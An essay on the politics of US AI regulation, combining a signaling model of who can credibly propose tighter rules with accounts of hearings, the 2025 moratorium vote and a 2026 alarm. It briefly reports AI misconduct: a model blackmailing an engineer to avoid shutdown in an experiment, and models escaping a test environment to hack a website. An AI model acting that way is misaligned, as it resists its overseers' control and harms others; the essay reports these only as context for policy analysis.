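Let *s* be the change in AI rules that the median voter, whose vote decides the outcome, would want if fully informed. It is +10 if AI is dangerous and the rules should be much tighter, 0 if the present rules are about right, and −10 if they do needless harm. Each extreme has probability *q* = 0.2, and the middle case has probability 0.6. The politician learns *s*, while voters know only the probabilities. The politician can propose tightening the rules by 6, loosening them by 6, or leaving them alone, and voters accept or reject the proposal.

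A skeptic of regulation always wants rules 4 points looser than the median voter would. If AI is dangerous, the median voter would want to move the rules from their present position of 0 to 10, and the skeptic would want 6, so the skeptic proposes tightening. If the present rules are about right, the skeptic wants −4, which is closer to the looser alternative at −6 than to 0, so the skeptic proposes loosening. The skeptic also proposes loosening if the present rules do harm. Voters can work out that the skeptic proposes tighter rules only when AI is dangerous. They accept the proposal because it leaves them 4 points from what they want instead of 10.

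A keen regulator wants rules 4 points tighter than the median voter does, and proposes a 6-point tightening both when AI is dangerous and when the present rules are about right. Voters initially give these cases probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, so on hearing the proposal they put the chance of danger at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent. They want rules 10 points tighter if AI is dangerous and no change if the present rules are about right. Accepting the proposal would therefore leave them an expected 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5 points from what they want, while rejecting it would leave them 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points away. So they reject it, even when the danger is real.

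| Who proposes tighter rules | When this politician would propose them | Voters' belief that AI is dangerous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic of regulation | Only if AI is dangerous | 100 percent | Voters accept |
| Keen regulator | If AI is dangerous or the rules are about right | 25 percent | Voters reject |

This resembles Calvert's point about biased advisers. Calvert takes the advisers' biases as given, whereas Cukierman and Tommasi derive each politician's proposals from his or her goals.

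The draft also has a version with an election. A politician who moves toward the other side wins votes by being closer to the center, but also convinces voters that circumstances favor the other side's policies, so they may prefer to elect the other side. For example, a Republican who says AI needs strict rules could persuade voters that they need a Democrat. The politician gains on balance if parties' positions vary for internal reasons more than circumstances vary. In that case, moderate changes still come mostly from the party that likes them, and only large and rare ones come mostly from the party that doesn't.

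Cukierman and Tommasi give the examples of Menachem Begin, a hawkish Israeli prime minister who returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in exchange for peace, and Carlos Menem, who came from Argentina's protectionist Peronist party but opened the country to markets. Cukierman and Tommasi also cite a collection of 13 cases of market reform, in which right-wing governments were responsible for only three, two of them military dictatorships. But people remember Begin and Menem because they were surprising, and some reforms do come from the politicians one would expect, as when Margaret Thatcher privatized British industry.

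### When the model fails

If voters already put the chance of danger above one in three, they will accept tighter rules no matter who proposes them. With *q*, their initial estimate, at 0.4, voters who heard the keen regulator propose such rules would raise their estimate to 67 percent and accept.

The politician's leaning also can't be too weak or too strong. A regulator who wanted rules only 2 points tighter than the median voter would leave adequate rules alone, so voters could trust that politician's warnings too. A skeptic who wanted them 8 points looser would have an ideal of 2 even if AI were dangerous. Since 2 is closer to 0 than to 6, that skeptic would do nothing, and a party made up of such skeptics will never produce a politician who acts on AI risk.

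A more serious problem in the case of AI is that voters can learn from a politician's choice only if the politician knows more than they do. Begin received intelligence reports on Egypt, but a senator with no technical adviser may know little more about future AI than a constituent who follows the news. The constituent may then attribute the senator's change of position to mood rather than to new information.

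The dispute must also be mainly about facts. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) separates issues of information, on which everyone could potentially agree, from issues of values, on which agreement is impossible. Whether people could lose control of a frontier model is a question of fact, but how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe is partly a question of values. A skeptic who changes sides on the second question may only have changed their values.

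A Republican who fears a primary has to satisfy Republicans rather than the median voter. Cukierman and Tommasi come closest to addressing this problem when they suggest that a group might accept a painful reform from its own representative but reject the same reform from an opponent. This resembles permission, except that the group accepts the reform because it has learned something.

### Hawley and Blumenthal

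By the end of 2025, no American president or party leader had done on AI what Nixon did on China. The closest was Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, who worked with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. In September 2023 they published a framework for an AI law that would require developers of the most advanced models to get a license from an independent oversight body. They were still working together in January 2024, at a hearing on AI and journalism.

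Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which followed on September 29, 2025, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI systems. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not deploy a model commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for violations at $1 million a day or more. Sponsoring the bill therefore exposed Hawley politically much more than a statement of concern would have, and he did it while, as FedScoop noted, a president of his own party was moving away from a safety-centered approach.

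Senator Hawley presented the AI evaluation bill in terms other Republicans could accept and repeat without sounding like Democrats. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), his office attacked Big Tech and promised to protect national security, civil liberties and workers.

Yet Hawley and Blumenthal were the bill's only sponsors when they introduced it. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had spent the summer trying to stop states from regulating AI, and it got no further that year. After two years of working together publicly, the two had not attracted a group of Republican followers. Hawley had attacked technology companies long before ChatGPT, so colleagues could learn little when he did it again, and Blumenthal's support was even less surprising. A bipartisan pair also can't protect colleagues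 from a committee chairman or a president who opposes the bill, and some may have thought it was a bad bill.

### A hearing about China

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by comparing AI to the space race. Members of both parties nevertheless asked about AI escaping human control, and Raja Krishnamoorthi said that no AI should be released until people knew it was safe, according to the committee's transcript (2025).

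Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a clip that he said showed the last humans fighting a rogue AI army in *The Matrix*. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Dunn not to worry because American companies do this research and publish it, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

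Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later sponsored the "kill switch" bill, asked about AI that does its own research and development, sometimes in ways "we can't control". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, answered that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line.

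Beall had made such questions easier to ask by telling the committee that America was in two races. One was with China, for economic and military advantage. The other, toward superintelligence, was "humanity against time". A Republican could talk about the second race without appearing to give up on the first. Beall also wanted a classified program to measure the risk of losing control, and perhaps a narrow dialogue with China.

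The emphasis on China also led alarmed members to consider other remedies. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked whether it was risky to put data centers abroad and whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Moran asked which line the Chinese must not cross. The bill that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced together that day would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi was also working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values, but he did not mention a Republican partner.

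In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most of the hearing was rhetoric about beating China, though he thought some of the questions were excellent. Both observations fit the idea that rivalry with China gave members permission to mention loss of control. But members who accepted both of Beall's races may have meant what they said about each.

### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

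On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have deterred states from regulating AI for ten years. The House had already passed the bill, with the moratorium in it, by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

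In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for AI and broadband, because budget bills can avoid the usual 60-vote threshold only if their provisions concern the budget. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. Opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband funds, not just of the $500 million Cruz had in mind.

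Hawley was among the first senators to object, Woolf reports. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's new law banning unauthorized AI imitations of musicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long".

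Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states also opposed the moratorium, as these senators did. The attorneys general, who came from both parties, had argued in May that it would wreck reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Their letter praised Trump's bill and his "vision of American AI dominance" before rejecting a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. A Republican senator could likewise support the president while opposing the moratorium. Still, governors of any party dislike losing power, so their opposition was less surprising than Sanders's history with Trump might suggest.

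By late June, Transformer had named six Republican senators who were unhappy with the moratorium (Blackburn, Hawley, Scott, Johnson, Rand Paul and Kevin Cramer) and two who were unsure. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus could have removed it.

That weekend Blackburn made a deal with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. On Monday morning, June 30, everyone thought the matter was settled, according to The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At eight o'clock Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, called Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes Davis urging viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. Davis also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay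 neutral.

Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, while advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole in the deal. Blackburn backed out that night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, cosponsored it. At about one in the morning, Beall told Woolf, "Everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." Cruz gave up his compromise and supported Blackburn's amendment, saying that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", as *The Hill* reported. The Senate voted at about 4:30 a.m., less than 24 hours after Davis's call.

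### Reading a lopsided vote

The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) treated the fight over the moratorium as a sign of bipartisan concern about AI. If that concern already existed, the vote may have revealed agreement that Republicans had kept quiet about while their leaders and the White House supported the moratorium. Some Republicans were probably relieved to vote against it.

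Cruz's vote shows that a senator could support the amendment without agreeing with it. Besides the six critics, the two who were unsure, and Collins, 43 Republicans voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. If he was right, dozens of these senators would have voted for a five-year moratorium a day earlier. But Cruz had an obvious reason to say so, and Beall's account of the missing votes suggests otherwise. Either way, senators learned that night about a possible loophole and which side was going to win, but nothing new about the dangers of AI.

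A better explanation for the margin, which Mowshowitz gives in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, is that nobody, not even Cruz, wanted to be on record for the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose. A senator who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and let an opponent run an advertisement accusing them of siding with Big Tech against children. Tillis, who did vote to keep it, had less to fear from that because he had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, though Mowshowitz says his vote had nothing to do with the amendment's content.

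The reasons senators gave had little to do with catastrophe. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Blackburn about children and copyright. IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes the defeat mainly to a Republican dispute over protecting children online. Greene came closer to the subject of catastrophe when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years, but she also called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. A senator who thought superintelligence impossible could still have had several good reasons to vote with the 99.

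Musicians' advocates, defenders of states' rights and people afraid of extinction could all oppose the moratorium for different reasons, because they only had to stop it. Mowshowitz points out that passing a bill takes a very different coalition. To pass an AI law, these groups would have to agree on a text. Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced an AI bill, and none of the other 97 senators who had voted with them against the moratorium joined as an original sponsor.

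The early Republican critics are better evidence for permission than the final vote count, because they opposed something the White House wanted while it still looked likely to pass. Republican governors and conservative broadcasters made that position easier to defend. Blackburn's reversal also shows how much her own side mattered. Democrats had opposed the moratorium all along, yet she made a deal with Cruz, then abandoned it within a day of Bannon and Davis objecting. Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried again before the end of the year, which suggests that not all 99 senators who voted against the moratorium thought it was wrong.

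## Alarming events and what they let officials do

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as a disaster, that moves a problem up the political agenda. It reaches officials of both parties at once, and sometimes it also opens a policy window, a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. Advocates can recruit an endorser or a Republican co-sponsor, but they can't control when a focusing event happens.

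### What disasters have done to the agenda and to the law

John Kingdon made both terms standard in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transportation policy in Washington. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists argue over for years, and politics, which changes with elections and the public mood. When a new problem or an election suddenly favors action, a window opens for someone with a finished proposal to promote it. Some windows open predictably, such as at the start of a new Congress. They close when people believe they have dealt with the problem, when a first attempt fails and nobody wants to try again, or when news coverage shifts to other subjects. Kingdon also found that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda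 by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry people already had or be followed by a second disaster.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured attention by congressional hearings and news coverage. He counted an event as potentially focusing if it was sudden, uncommon, and either harmful or a hint of greater harm to come. The harm also had to fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public had to learn of the event at the same time.

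Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents could all draw attention, but their effects on law differed. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed Congress for measures they had already worked out, so the discussion turned to prevention. No comparable group of experts pressed Congress after hurricanes, and it mostly argued about relief. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later, after more than a decade of deadlock. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 got at least as much attention, but Congress passed nothing on the scale of the oil act because the two sides in the fight over nuclear power already held fixed positions.

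The oil case is closely relevant to AI because one of the main obstacles had been whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The law that passed did not override them. The spill made continued deadlock very hard to explain to voters who had seen the dead birds, though it did not settle the argument on its merits.

### Why inaction becomes the position that needs defending

Doing nothing is normally safe for a legislator because voters can't easily trace the result to anyone. A focusing event makes inaction riskier by setting a date after which a challenger can ask what the legislator did once everybody knew about the danger. A legislator who wants to act can also cite the event if the new law turns out to be costly.

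In the worked example, speaking had a net value of 4 − 8 = −4 and silence was worth 0. Suppose an event lowers the value of silence to −3 and gives the official an excuse that cuts the harm from a successful attack from 20 to 16. Speaking is now worth 4 − (0.4 × 16) = −2.4, which is better than −3, so the official speaks without having learned anything new about the danger. When the event leaves the news and the value of silence returns to 0, the official goes quiet again, even though the excuse still works.

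An official in this position will look for the least exposed way of not being silent. A demand for a briefing will often do.

### ChatGPT and the summit at Bletchley Park

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release was sudden, and legislators learned of it at the same time as the public, but it fits Birkland's definition poorly because it was not a disaster. Legislators could also try ChatGPT themselves, which most had not done with any earlier AI system.

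A burst of official activity followed. In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that the government should license the most capable models. The extinction statement came out two weeks later. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. President Biden's executive order of October 30 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

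Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a plan for AI legislation in June and held much of the Senate's discussion in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake. They lead an organization that campaigns for open policymaking, and they objected at the time. A closed meeting can help senators learn, because they can ask naive questions without looking foolish. But it can't do much to give them permission to act, because the voters and activists they fear never see which colleagues are worried. The meetings produced a roadmap in May 2024, but no law on frontier models.

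Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted a summit on AI at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ministers who warned of such harm could then cite an agreement among governments, which gave them much better political cover than a campaign group's letter. The declaration was not binding, though Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

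ChatGPT changed what officials could say and led governments to create new bodies, but it did not lead to a law on frontier models in either country. Kingdon's account suggests one reason is that hardly anyone had a finished bill when the policy window opened. Hawley and Blumenthal did not publish their licensing framework until September 2023, and it was only an outline. Biden could issue his order without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump revoked it without one on his first day back in office.

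### Coxon's warning and the week that followed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and Anthropic reported a similar scare. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, quit Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. He posted that the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone this decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Evan Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed about the danger but kept their jobs. On September 12, Dario Amodei published his call for companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed within hours.

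None of this was a disaster like an oil spill. The table sets the AI events against Birkland's conditions.

| Birkland's condition | ChatGPT, 2022 | Break-ins, summer 2026 | Coxon's warning, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncommon | Yes | Less so with each new case | Yes, though others had warned before |
| Harmful, or a hint of worse | Mostly a hint | Some harm, and a hint of worse | A prediction only |
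| Concentrated in one place or group | No | Yes, on the sites attacked | No |
| Known to officials and the public together | Yes | No, the companies knew first | Yes |

The break-ins were the stronger evidence because they had happened. But the companies learned of them first and could choose when and how to describe them, so the news shocked everyone else less. Coxon's post got a larger response, even though it contained no new technical finding.

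By September 11, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, Solender reported. Until that weekend, the argument over AI in Washington had mostly concerned data centers and their electricity, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, now wanted to "slow down the pace of development". Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

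Democrats risked little by making these demands, because Republicans controlled both chambers and no one could expect Democrats to deliver. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress" and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. He may well have meant it, but an alarm eight weeks before an election gives the party out of power reason to call for action while waiting until after the election to pursue it.

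The senior House Democrat who doubted the extinction warnings, the ranking member of a committee, told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," but only anonymously. Doubt was apparently the view that House Democrats needed to hide that week, so the event had changed which position a member had to defend, at least in that party.

### Thune, Trump and the Republicans who contradicted the president

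On Monday, September 14, reporters asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He said it carried "some potential consequential risks" and, of the most advanced models, that "guardrails there make sense to me". He also asked for a light touch and said that somebody always describes the worst case. Thune had once chaired the Commerce Committee and had worked on AI bills for years, so he probably learned little from a week of headlines, but they led to a question he had to answer.

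Trump gave the opposite answer the same day, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and calling efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Johnson was more careful, saying that the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated and that companies could "self-police" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

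More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the cable network MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, even though President Trump had called the danger a hoax, which should have made it harder for his party to mention it. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarizes the network's report. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier". John Kennedy of Louisiana described "The Terminator risk", meaning that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people.

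Cramer's remark suggests that voters were one source of permission. If Republican voters also disliked the president's position, contradicting him was less dangerous than it looked. Thune was another possible source, since a senator could now agree with the majority leader instead of defying the president. Trump's own post may also have backfired by changing the question from "Is AI dangerous?", which invites a vague reply, to "Is it a hoax?", which many Republicans could answer with a plain no without committing themselves to anything.

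The break was also small, involving a dozen or so of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, or about one in twenty. Some of them were not new to the subject. Cramer and Josh Hawley, who told MS NOW that Congress had a legitimate role, had both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who said "It's not a hoax", was retiring and so needed no one's permission to speak. He seems to have been responding to evidence, since he pointed to what Anthropic and other companies had seen, though he wanted regulation to begin with the industry. Norman and Van Drew, who usually stayed close to Trump, are better examples of people whom the event freed to speak.

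Johnson tried to take the political cover away again. "We've all seen this movie before," he said, noting that the election was 49 days away and suggesting that the media were getting worked up over a manufactured catastrophe. Focusing events are commonly open to this kind of dismissal. An oil slick is there whatever anyone says about it, but people can dispute whether a resignation and some hacked websites amount to an emergency.

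The best evidence that Republican senators were not all privately terrified is their weekly policy lunch on September 15, one day after Thune's remarks. Several of them told Roll Call that AI regulation did not come up in any depth, even though a closed meeting with colleagues was one of the safest places to raise concerns. They had other urgent business, and some may have talked elsewhere, but low priority explains the lack of in-depth discussion better than hidden fear does.

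### Old bills and a new reason to vote for them

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders that week for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. In a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. The two senators had no such doubts themselves, having introduced the bill a year earlier. Hawley was still promoting it in spring 2026, when he told a reporter it was "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The line about doubts was meant for their colleagues, so that senators who had ignored the bill for a year could support it now without admitting a mistake.

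Much the same was true of other bills in circulation. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran already had their "kill switch" bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had their FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. All of these legislators fit Kingdon's account of people who have a solution and are waiting for their problem to become urgent.

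The bill most likely to pass was one that Thune was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. On September 10, senators expected to introduce the new bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the next morning, they were disagreeing over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

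The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

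People who agreed about the danger disagreed about overriding state laws, as had happened with oil. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, safety groups and many Democrats feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed both light-touch regulation and letting a weak federal standard override state laws. She published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

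On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill by then "would be impossible", though he planned to ask for unanimous consent to a short bill requiring a kill switch that the companies themselves would control. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their AI safety talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

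The alarm may even have made this deal harder. In August, Democrats could accept a modest bill as the best available. After Coxon, such a bill looked weak, and Democrats who expected their party to win the Senate in November had good reason to hold out for more. Republicans, with Trump calling the danger a hoax, had no similar reason to concede more.

### A proposed ban and a signed accord

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act before the end of September. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. Sanders had wanted strong limits on AI companies before September, so the event hardly changed his mind. By November, Casar was saying that a narrower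 ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block without a vote. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Warner said he had not talked to a member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. Cruz objected, blocking the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

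Cruz thus took whatever blame there was, and up to 52 other Republicans never had to reveal how they would have voted. Cruz said the board would have too much power and that Congress should not legislate hastily. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored the bill, told reporters that the Senate should come back before the election if a "catastrophic event" occurred, and otherwise take the subject up afterwards. Although Schatz already wanted to act, he was telling colleagues that it would take a catastrophe to interrupt the campaign and that September's event was not enough.

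Meanwhile, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other executives. Trump and the companies then signed an accord stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It lists steps for doing so and says it may make sense to turn them into laws "over time". When reporters asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

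The accord gained deadlines in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline would be breaking a promise to the president but would not be acting illegally.

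That is still more than one would expect from a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks before the lunch and never took it back. A signed accord let him respond to public worry without admitting he had been wrong, and it gave Johnson something to praise when reporters asked about legislation.

The administration had used much stronger powers before anyone in Congress panicked. On June 12, three months before Coxon's post, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. This was the most forceful federal act of 2026 against a frontier model, and it happened without a vote or a famous warning. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described the withdrawal in an October article on what it called a de facto licensing system. In August, the government added a voluntary security review for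 advanced models before release. An administration that already has legal authority needs a policy window far less than a legislator does.

### Evidence, permission and the calendar

The events of September 2026 mainly changed what politicians said. Party leaders who had been talking about electricity costs were now answering questions about human survival, and a number of Republicans contradicted their president on the record. Few of the AI bills were new, though they got more attention and some got more vocal sponsors. Congress took no action on binding rules, and the one AI measure the House passed that week dealt with the cost of data centers' electricity.

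Calls for action came mostly from Democrats. The bills were less partisan, since all the main ones except Warner's and the Sanders ban had sponsors or negotiators from both parties. Control of the floor was more partisan than either, because the Republican leaders, Johnson and Thune, decided what came to a vote and neither brought up a safety bill.

The break-ins were public before September 8, but few members responded by demanding emergency action. Dozens did so within three days of Coxon's post, which described what some insiders believed. This order of events suggests that news of the break-ins alone did not prompt the demands. The summer recess doesn't explain the delay, because Congress was still away when members started posting. But insiders' beliefs are evidence too, especially when one of them gives up shares in a company about to go public, and a legislator who had dismissed such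 talk as advertising could reasonably have been shaken. Some members had also been worried earlier in the year, as the House roundtable in April showed.

The event probably affected different members differently. Some Democrats seem to have learned something new from it, while others gained an occasion to act. For Republicans like Norman and Van Drew, it probably served mostly as permission, which Thune and the polls also helped provide. Hawley, Blumenthal and Lieu probably gained only an audience, and the ranking Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong seems not to have changed position. No one seems to have asked the same members privately about extinction in both August and October, which would be needed to determine the relative size of these effects.

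Congress passed nothing in three weeks, but that is too little time to call the window a failure. Solender notes that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, and his example is the Congress that followed the COVID pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. That Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law and the first major gun safety law in decades. The infrastructure bill took until November 2021 and the semiconductor bill until the summer of 2022. The gun law passed a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, but no AI event has been remotely comparable to that shooting.

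### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. In exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The result gave politicians a number to quote, but it is little evidence of concern about catastrophe, because the question grouped people afraid of extinction with people angry about local power infrastructure.

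They used it almost at once. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made regulating AI a key part of his challenge to Schumer for the Senate leadership (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, asking for a plan ready on the first day and naming three priorities: affordability, accountability and AI safety (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement before systems advanced "beyond our ability to control them". Ten weeks earlier, such a proposal would have come from the edge of the party. Hickenlooper, a moderate and former businessman, presented it as a way for Democrats to win voters' trust.

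Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). He lost the leadership contest, but it was also about the filibuster and whether the party needed a new face, so the result was not a verdict on AI. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) describes the result as a choice of the more moderate candidate.

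Democrats will also have the power to subpoena AI companies from January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations they have promised, on subjects ranging from Nvidia and its dealings with the Commerce Department to data centers and surveillance. Investigations suit a party whose members agree that something is wrong but not yet on what to do about it. They could also uncover the documents that the next warnings rely on.

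On December 7, Schumer put a ban on stock trading by officials, health insurance subsidies and the repeal of Trump's tariffs in his first group of planned bills, calling them "simple things that you can draft". He put stricter guardrails on AI in a second, "medium-term" group that needs more work in committee, according to Associated Press' *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading* (2026). A new Congress is one of Kingdon's predictable windows for policy change, but advocates for every other cause are trying to use it too.

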